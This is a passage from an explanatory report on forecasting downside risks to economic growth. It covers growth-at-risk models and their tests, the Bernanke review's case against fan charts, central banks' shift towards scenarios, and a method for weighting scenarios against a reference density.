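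All these models can go wrong if the link between finance and growth changes. Reichlin told Brookings that new monetary policies and financial innovations might explain why the yield curve predicts some recessions and not others. One response is to let the slopes change over time, as *Time-Varying Quantile VAR Models* does, but each period's estimates then depend on even fewer bad outcomes.

### Machine learning, company reports and better tails

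Machine learning can use many indicators without first combining them into an index. Adrian, Chen and colleagues predicted the 5 per cent quantile of growth in American industrial production one month ahead. Their method adds predictors one at a time, each time choosing the one most closely related to the tail after controlling for those already in the model and others correlated with them. They chose from 111 candidate predictors, re-estimated the model every month on the latest 420 months of data, and made 225 forecasts from January 2006 to October 2024.

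| Method | Average pinball loss (thousandths) |
|---|---|
| Random forest, version that splits on the mean | 1.45 |
| Selecting predictors one at a time | 1.46 |
| Random forest, version that splits on quantiles | 1.48 |
| GARCH | 1.60 |
| Lasso, which shrinks weak predictors to zero | 1.69 |

The random forests average the results of 2,000 decision trees. The selection method did 9 per cent better than a GARCH model that used only past production, but the difference was not statistically significant. Such a small gain from 111 indicators, over almost nineteen years of monthly data, suggests that better algorithms alone will not solve the problem.

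Adrian, Chen and colleagues also ran simulations in which only five predictors mattered. With 500 observations and 110 candidates, their method found each of the five about 90 per cent of the time in the simplest case. With 100 observations and 220 candidates, roughly what a quarterly study of GDP has, it found each of them only about 10 per cent of the time and picked three or four irrelevant ones. Lists of the drivers of growth-at-risk from quarterly data therefore deserve little trust.

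In the monthly data, the method consistently selected housing and labour market indicators. It selected financial indicators intermittently, with peaks around the global financial crisis and the pandemic. The NFCI was strongly correlated with employment and house prices. Both findings fit the Brookings argument that the index partly reflects the real economy. Yet the method still selected financial variables after accounting for the other variables, which Plagborg-Møller and colleagues would not have expected.

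Text may also provide early information. In *Words Matter*, Isler (2025) built a weekly index from 766,847 annual and quarterly reports that American companies filed between 1994 and 2024. The index counts positive and negative words in the sections on risks and business prospects, compares them with the same company's report a year earlier, and gives larger companies more weight. Isler used it to predict the 5 per cent quantile of GDP growth one quarter ahead, and reports that it outperformed the NFCI.

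The test can cover only about 40 forecasts, from 2015 onwards, because each forecast uses the previous 80 quarters of data and the index needs a year of earlier reports before it can begin. Only two outcomes should fall below the 5 per cent quantile in that time, and the only recession was during the pandemic, which company managers had no special ability to foresee.

*Reading the Room with AI* tested an index of disagreement among Fed policymakers, built from the Fed's minutes by a language model trained to recognise the wording of formal dissents. Adding the index to the 123-series benchmark reduced the loss over the whole distribution by 4.1 per cent but did not improve forecasts of the low quantiles. When the benchmark also included the NFCI, the index improved forecasts of the 5 to 25 per cent quantiles by 4.5 per cent. The gain came at the 20 and 25 per cent quantiles, and the forecast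 of the 5 per cent quantile, which is growth-at-risk itself, got 1.3 per cent worse. The study deserves more confidence than most because its main tests were fixed in dated records before any forecasts were made.

Adrian, Sasaki and Wang's method for estimating the far tail, described earlier, improves the size of the warning more than its timing. In simulations modelled on the American data, the standard method consistently underestimated the low quantiles of year-ahead growth, and its estimates of expected shortfall were about twice as far off as the new method's. In their long American data set, growth-at-risk in a year with average financial conditions was −2.6 per cent under the standard method and −1.4 per cent under the new one. A central bank using the standard method would see a serious recession risk even in an ordinary year, which makes a real warning harder to notice.

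The counts of how often growth fell outside the predicted range don't show whether the range shifted before recessions or after they had begun. The earliest forecasts also relied on very little data. The forecast for the start of 1895 used only two years of it.

### From the current quarter to three years ahead

Financial data are most clearly useful before other figures for the same period are published. In Plagborg-Møller and colleagues' model, the latest surveys and employment figures available on 1 April 2020 still covered the period before the pandemic lockdowns, and forecasts based on them had hardly moved. Adding the March market data shifted the distribution for growth downwards, but the forecast was still far from the eventual collapse, and the lockdowns had already begun. In early 2009, by contrast, real indicators for October and November already showed output falling, so December's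 market data only confirmed the decline.

Financial conditions seem to add little to forecasts of next quarter's growth once a model includes a good index of real activity. The Brookings tests showed almost no gain at this horizon, and Lin and Song found no significant asymmetry either. A forecaster who lowers the mean forecast when surveys and employment weaken will capture most of the available information about recession risk.

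The evidence is better for the year ahead, where the asymmetry was significant and the NFCI reduced the loss at low quantiles by 16 per cent. These results justify watching financial conditions alongside other indicators. They do not show that growth-at-risk falls before a recession starts, since a model can also score well by predicting how deep a recession will be once it is under way. Such a prediction is still valuable, because a central bank that had learned in the autumn of 2008 how bad the following year could be would have had good reason to cut interest rates faster.

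Liang argues that a crisis needs both a shock and a vulnerable financial system, and that financial data can reveal only the vulnerability. On this view, a growth-at-risk estimate for two or three years ahead describes how much damage a shock would do, so it would be unfair to judge it by whether a recession followed. The estimate would also be hard to test, because a country may be vulnerable for years without suffering a shock.

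Gertler's figures show that credit booms are only a weak warning of financial crises. In an international history of crises, credit booms typically appeared about three years before a crisis, and credit spreads began to rise only about a year before. But after two years of above-average credit growth, a crisis followed only 4.9 per cent of the time, compared with 2.8 per cent otherwise. In the earlier example of a rate cut as insurance, the threshold for acting was 1 in 21, or 4.8 per cent. By that standard, a regulator would be barely justified in taking precautions after every such boom, and no crisis would follow about 95 times out of 100.

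## Should a central bank publish probabilities or scenarios?

A central bank can explain downside risk by publishing probabilities, usually as a fan chart, or scenarios, which describe what would happen if named assumptions came true. In April 2024 the former Fed chair Ben Bernanke advised the Bank of England to drop its fan charts and publish scenarios.

### The Bernanke review

The Bank of England's governing board announced in July 2023 that Bernanke would review the Bank's forecasting, after inflation had far exceeded its projections. In one of his twelve recommendations, he called for the Bank to eliminate the fan charts. He thought they had weak conceptual foundations, conveyed little that the Bank could not say more directly, and got little attention from the public. He called their construction "uncomfortably ad hoc", because the committee seemed to adjust the width and skew with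 little or no basis in data. He also wanted the Bank to stop publishing mean forecasts and to describe the balance of risks in words.

Bernanke recommended that the committee and its staff agree on alternative scenarios early in each forecast round and publish some of them. According to City AM's *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform after Bernanke*, he expected scenarios to show the public the reasons for a decision and how well the policy would work if the committee was wrong about the economy. For example, a committee might expect inflation to return to target but raise its interest rate anyway because it fears wages will keep rising. A scenario with persistent wage growth would explain that decision, which would look like a mistake if the committee published only its central forecast.

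The Bank of England (2024) promised in its reply to act on all twelve recommendations. It agreed that fan charts had not been an effective way to tell the public about risks, but left open whether scenarios could replace them. It also thought scenarios might show differences of view within the committee, whose members otherwise have to agree on one forecast.

### The defence of fan charts

*The Bernanke Review*, compiled by Aikman and Barwell, contains 28 essays by economists who follow the Bank, many of them its former officials. Even those who defended fan charts saw room for improvement. Kate Barker, who sat on the rate-setting committee from 2001 to 2010, thought the charts in their existing form had probably outlived their usefulness. She recalled that the committee widened the fans during the financial crisis, but that it never seemed the right time to say uncertainty had fallen. She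 added that very wide fans could make less informed readers think the Bank did not know what it was doing.

Richard Barwell objected that policy should depend on the mean of all possible outcomes, which scenarios cannot show. Suppose the committee thinks inflation of 2 per cent is most likely but sees some risk of an energy shock that would raise it to 5 per cent. If the chance of the shock is 5 per cent, mean inflation is 2.15 per cent. If the chance is 30 per cent, the mean is 2.9 per cent. A reader who sees only the two scenarios knows the risk is upwards but can't tell whether it justifies a higher interest rate. Barwell accepted that the mean and the skew are very hard to estimate, but he valued a process that forces the committee to try.

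David Aikman was more concerned about accountability, because outsiders can check a fan chart's calibration over many years and he saw no clear way to do the same for scenarios. A scenario's assumptions almost never come true exactly, so a wrong path does not prove that the scenario was wrong. Bank staff can rerun a forecast with actual energy prices, as they did for August 2021, but outsiders usually cannot.

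Charles Goodhart pointed out that there are so many possible scenarios that choosing a few is even more ad hoc than drawing a fan chart. Barker expected questions whenever the Bank dropped a scenario it had used before. She also warned that a scenario with different taxes or public spending might look like advice to the government or inside knowledge of its plans.

These critics are right that scenarios can't do everything a fan chart does. But several of them were defending a better fan chart than the one Bernanke had reviewed. If the committee sets the skew by guesswork, the published mean only looks precise. Either format would probably also have failed to prevent the errors of 2021 and 2022. An economist whom Aikman and Barwell quote without naming blamed those errors on judgements about the economy, which would have driven policy however the Bank had presented them.

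### What central banks publish now

The Bank of England has since moved a long way towards scenarios. Adrian and colleagues date its first regular scenarios to November 2025, although Bauer and colleagues mention some in its May 2025 report. In April 2026, as the war in the Middle East pushed up energy prices, the Bank published three scenarios and no baseline.

By November 2026 the Bank of England's rate-setting committee was again describing a single path for inflation. The Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* for that month announced a rise in the interest rate to 4 per cent. According to its summary, inflation was 3.5 per cent in September and should reach around 5 per cent by the middle of 2027 before it falls. The speed of the fall would depend on energy prices, on how firms and workers set prices and wages, and on demand. The summary gives no probabilities, so it doesn't show how likely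 the committee thinks inflation of 6 or 7 per cent is.

In April 2025 the Bank of Canada published two scenarios for American trade policy instead of a baseline forecast. It did not say which was more likely, because it thought that any single forecast would seem more precise than it was. Sweden's Riksbank has published scenarios regularly since 2023, each with its own path for the interest rate. Armenia's central bank has abandoned the baseline forecast.

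The ECB rarely used scenarios before the pandemic. In June 2020 its staff prepared three scenarios, mild, severe and very severe, and then chose one as the baseline. They have since used scenarios for the energy shock that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, for American tariffs and, in 2026, for the war in the Middle East.

The Federal Reserve does roughly the opposite. It still publishes fan charts but keeps its staff's scenarios confidential for about five years. It introduced the charts in 2017, after the Bank of England and a few others had done so, as Central Banking's *Federal Reserve publishes its first fan chart* reported. In January 2025 the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, said that the staff usually showed policymakers six or seven alternatives to the baseline. Bernanke has proposed that the Fed publish scenarios after each meeting.

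The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, surveyed 25 central banks in *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026). About 25 per cent of them published scenarios before the pandemic, and about 45 per cent did in 2025. Almost 75 per cent still published fan charts, hardly fewer than in 2019. At least a fifth must therefore publish both, so the new scenarios have mostly been added to fan charts rather than replacing them. Some central banks now give their fan charts less prominence.

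The BIS sees good reasons for the shift. A fan chart based on past forecast errors can become too wide to be useful after a shock like the pandemic. It is also a poor way to describe a future with two distinct paths. In 2020, for example, the outlook depended on whether a vaccine would arrive soon, and a central path halfway between the two possibilities was a poor guide to either.

But scenarios are difficult to design. Readers learn little from one close to the baseline, and may dismiss one far from it as too unlikely to matter. The central bank's own response makes the design harder. In a BIS simulation, a rise in demand adds 2 percentage points to inflation over two years if the interest rate does not change, but only half as much if the central bank raises it. If a central bank publishes only the path with lower inflation, readers may wonder why it needs to raise rates.

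Central banks also disagree about whether to keep a central forecast when uncertainty is extreme. According to a separate BIS report, some prioritize alternative scenarios after a large shock, while others see the central forecast as an anchor that households and firms need.

### What readers understand

Bernanke's claim that fan charts convey little useful information is partly about readers, and economists can test that part. In *Anchors aweigh*, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues showed inflation forecasts in different formats to 300 members of the British public and 75 experts. The formats included a range that should contain 99 per cent of outcomes, a dot plot of nine forecasters' predictions, and a "speedometer", a dial marked with the probabilities of different ranges. The table compares the public's results for each format with those for a plain point forecast. The last two columns show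 the percentage-point change in the share of correct answers.

| Format | Ease of reading (seven-point scale) | Finding the most likely value | Judging the probability of a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan chart | −0.8 | −1 | +50 |
| Range | −1.2 | +1 | +17 |
| Dot plot | −1.0 | −2 | 0 |
| Box and whisker | −1.3 | −6 | +42 |
| Speedometer | −1.7 | +6 | +42 |

None of the differences in finding the most likely value was statistically significant, so adding information about uncertainty did not stop people from reading the central forecast. The fan chart helped them most with the probabilities. With a point forecast, the correct answer to the probability question was that the chart did not provide enough information, but more than three quarters of the public gave a probability anyway. Fewer than a quarter therefore answered correctly, so even with a gain of 50 points, at least a quarter of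 the public misread the fan chart.

McMahon and colleagues then tested what happens when a forecast turns out to be wrong. They showed 1,600 people twelve years of inflation in an imaginary economy and asked them to predict the next three, paying them more for accurate predictions. Participants saw the central bank's forecast, either as a point or as a fan chart, and could revise their predictions. They then learned the first year's inflation, which differed from the forecast by a random amount, and saw the bank's revised forecast.

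At first, people who saw a point forecast stayed slightly closer to the central bank's numbers than people who saw a fan chart. After the bank's forecast missed, the fan-chart group stayed closer, because their predictions moved away from the bank's much less. People moved away especially after a large error that took inflation further from its usual level. Participants also underestimated how uncertain inflation was, and fan charts, especially those covering 90 per cent of outcomes, made their estimates more realistic. McMahon and colleagues compare the fan chart to an insurance policy, since the bank gives up a little influence now to protect its reputation later.

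This is good evidence that the public can use a fan chart. It is weaker evidence that the public does, because the participants had the bands explained to them and were paid to concentrate. Sushil Wadhwani, a former member of the Bank's committee, noted in his response to Bernanke that only a tiny fraction of the population reads the Bank's publications. The results of McMahon and colleagues favour fan charts over point forecasts, but they do not show whether people would learn more from a scenario, because the study did not test any.

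### How to weight scenarios

The Fed's December 2018 staff briefing, the Tealbook, contained a scenario for a recession that began in financial markets and, in the same chapter, a density for the staff's forecast of growth. The scenario described how such a recession might develop but gave no probability for it. The density gave the probability of very low growth without separating the causes, so policymakers could not find the probability of a financial recession in either.

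Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk*, proposed a way to connect the two. Their method takes a density that the central bank already trusts, which they call the reference, and looks for the mix of scenarios that comes closest to it. If p₀ is the density for the baseline and p₁ to pₙ are the densities for the scenarios, the mixture is

f(y) = α₀p₀(y) + α₁p₁(y) + … + αₙpₙ(y)

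The weights α₀ to αₙ cannot be negative, and they add up to one.

A scenario usually comes as a single path, so the economist first has to turn it into a density. The method considers all densities with the scenario's central value and picks the one closest to the baseline density. If the baseline is a normal curve and the scenario specifies a new mean, the method shifts the curve to that mean without changing its shape. A financial crisis scenario then has the same symmetric spread as an ordinary year, which probably understates how bad a crisis could be.

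To measure how closely the mixture f matches the reference p, the method uses the expected misclassification rate (EMR):

EMR = ∫ f(y)p(y) / [f(y) + p(y)] dy

Suppose a fair coin decides whether a growth figure is drawn from f or from p. A statistician who knows both curves sees the figure but not the coin, and works out the probability that the figure came from each curve. The EMR is the average probability the statistician gives to the wrong curve. It is 0.5 if the curves are identical, because the figure then provides no clue, and close to zero if they hardly overlap.

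Suppose for simplicity that the only question is whether output will contract. The baseline gives a contraction a 5 per cent chance, a credit crunch scenario gives it 65 per cent, and the reference gives it 20 per cent. With a weight of w on the credit crunch, the mixture matches the reference when

0.05 × (1 − w) + 0.65 × w = 0.20, so w = 0.25

The baseline alone has an EMR of 0.474, and the mixture reaches the maximum of 0.5.

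A scenario's weight measures how useful it is for reproducing the reference, given the other scenarios available, so a weight of 0.25 on the credit crunch does not mean that a credit crunch has a 25 per cent chance. Suppose the staff had instead prepared a mild slowdown, in which a contraction has a 35 per cent chance. Matching the same reference would then require a weight of 0.5 on the adverse scenario. The weight doubles because the scenario is milder, even though the economy has not changed and the risk of a contraction is still 20 per cent.

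The weights are probabilities only in a special case. The baseline, the scenarios and the reference must all come from the same model, and the assumptions must cover every possibility without overlapping. A central bank could, for example, run one model for oil prices below $80, between $80 and $120, and above $120. The overall density would then be

p(y) = Σ p(y | Aⱼ) × P(Aⱼ)

where P(Aⱼ) is the probability of each price range, and the weights would equal those probabilities. Real sets of scenarios are seldom like this. In December 2007 the Board staff had one scenario for a worse housing slump and another for a credit crunch, and the United States then had both.

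### The test on December 2007

Adrian and colleagues applied the method to the Board staff's scenarios for growth in 2008, first with the New York Fed's density as the reference and then with the more optimistic one from the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

| Scenario | Growth in 2008 (per cent) | Weight, New York Fed density | Weight, survey density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.3 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
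| Greater housing correction | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Credit crunch | −0.4 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Stronger domestic demand | 1.7 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| More room to grow | 1.9 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Greater cost pressure | 1.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Interest rate that markets expected | 1.6 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| *EMR of the baseline alone* | | 0.396 | 0.419 |
| *EMR of the mixture* | | 0.430 | 0.452 |

The credit crunch scenario gets a substantial weight against the New York Fed's density but almost none against the survey's. The housing correction scenario gets almost no weight against either, because its growth rate is too close to the baseline's to help match the lower tail. Its low weight is therefore not evidence that housing was a minor risk.

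The "more room to grow" scenario is another example of why the weights are not probabilities. It assumed that the economy's productive capacity was growing faster than the staff thought. It gets as much weight as the credit crunch because its growth rate of 1.9 per cent is near the peak of the New York Fed's density, not because anyone at the New York Fed believed potential growth was faster. Adrian and colleagues left out another scenario, with stronger demand and exports, because it had the same growth rate and was therefore redundant. If they had dropped "more room to grow" instead, the scenario with stronger demand and exports would have received its weight.

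The weights are equal partly because Adrian and colleagues do not let any scenario have more weight than the baseline. They also add a small penalty that keeps every weight above zero. Against the New York Fed's density, three scenarios reached the baseline's weight, so the credit crunch's weight of 0.24 might have been different without the cap. Against the survey density, "more room to grow" alone has an EMR of 0.469, better than the mixture's 0.452, so the restrictions made the match worse.

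Even the best mixture covered the lower tail poorly. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the chance of a contraction at 22 per cent in the mixture, close to the 25 per cent in the New York Fed's density. But the chance of growth below −2 per cent is only about 2 per cent in the mixture, compared with about 10 per cent in the New York Fed's density. The worst domestic scenario was too mild, and all the domestic scenarios came from a single model, which left out the bank runs and forced sales that can turn a downturn into a crisis. The Board staff had also prepared a separate set of international scenarios, one of which included a downside risk to American growth, so the test slightly understates the downside risk that policymakers had been told about.

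For such gaps, Adrian and colleagues suggested in 2025 adding an artificial "backstop" scenario with a very wide spread. Its centre is the median of the scenarios' central forecasts, and its 70 per cent interval runs from the lowest lower bound of any scenario to the highest upper bound. For December 2007, the centre would be about 1.4 per cent and the interval would run from −1.6 to 3.1 per cent. If the backstop gets a large weight, the staff's scenarios have missed something. The backstop has no economic story behind it, so the staff would still have to work out what was missing and write a more severe scenario.

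### A calmer year

The method did better with the scenarios of December 2018. The mixture came close to a perfect match with the New York Fed's *Outlook-at-Risk* density for growth, with an EMR of 0.492. The baseline got a weight of 0.48 and the financial recession 0.07. Against the Board's own density for the same year, which was close to the baseline, the recession's weight was only 0.003.

The weights also depend on which variables the economist includes. When Adrian and colleagues matched growth and inflation together, the weight on a foreign slowdown rose from 0.17 to 0.38, because that scenario combined weaker growth with lower inflation, as the reference did. The weight on a scenario in which spending was more sensitive to interest rates fell from 0.13 to 0.03.

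Adrian and colleagues warn against treating the weights as probabilities, but their own wording can lead readers to do so. In a model summary for policymakers, they refer to the weight "on the Baseline materializing one year ahead". Most people who read that almost half the weight is on the baseline materialising will think the baseline has almost a 50 per cent chance.

### Early uses and the choice of reference

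Stéphane Lhuissier of the Banque de France has applied the method to the June 2025 projections of the Eurosystem, which consists of the ECB and the national central banks of the euro area, using the ECB's Survey of Professional Forecasters as the reference. Lhuissier went beyond describing risks and used the result to work out the best path for the interest rate.

Economists at the Bank of England have combined the three scenarios of April 2026 into a mixture distribution. Three years ahead, the mixture captured about 87 per cent of the inflation risk in the Decision Maker Panel, a survey of British companies. For the Bank's interest rate, the scenarios covered only about the middle half of the outcomes that market prices implied for the following year. Investors therefore saw roughly a one-in-four chance of a rate below the scenarios' range and the same chance of a rate above it. A central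 bank that publishes scenarios without a baseline would benefit from knowing how much of the risk they cover.

The main objection is that errors in the reference density carry over to the result. In December 2007, an official who trusted the survey density would have given the credit crunch a weight of 0.01, a few weeks before the Fed made an emergency rate cut. The mixture also matched the survey density better than it matched the New York Fed's, mainly because the survey gave so little probability to bad outcomes. A good match therefore doesn't show that either the scenarios or the reference is right.

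Adrian and colleagues recommend repeating the exercise with every plausible reference and reporting the range of weights. For the credit crunch, that range would have been 0.01 to 0.24. It includes the threshold of about 5 per cent from the earlier example of a rate cut as insurance, so a policymaker who mistook the weights for probabilities could have used them to justify either cutting or not cutting. The method is more useful for finding gaps in a set of scenarios, because the staff can see which part of the reference the mixture does not cover and write a scenario for it.

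A central bank can also state how likely it thinks each scenario is. Private forecasting firms often do this because their clients ask for it. The New York Fed's staff did it for years, using judgement to set the probabilities, and their density forecast for 2008 was a weighted combination of scenarios. Stated probabilities can be wrong too, but outsiders can compare them with what happens, and committee members who disagree can say by how much.
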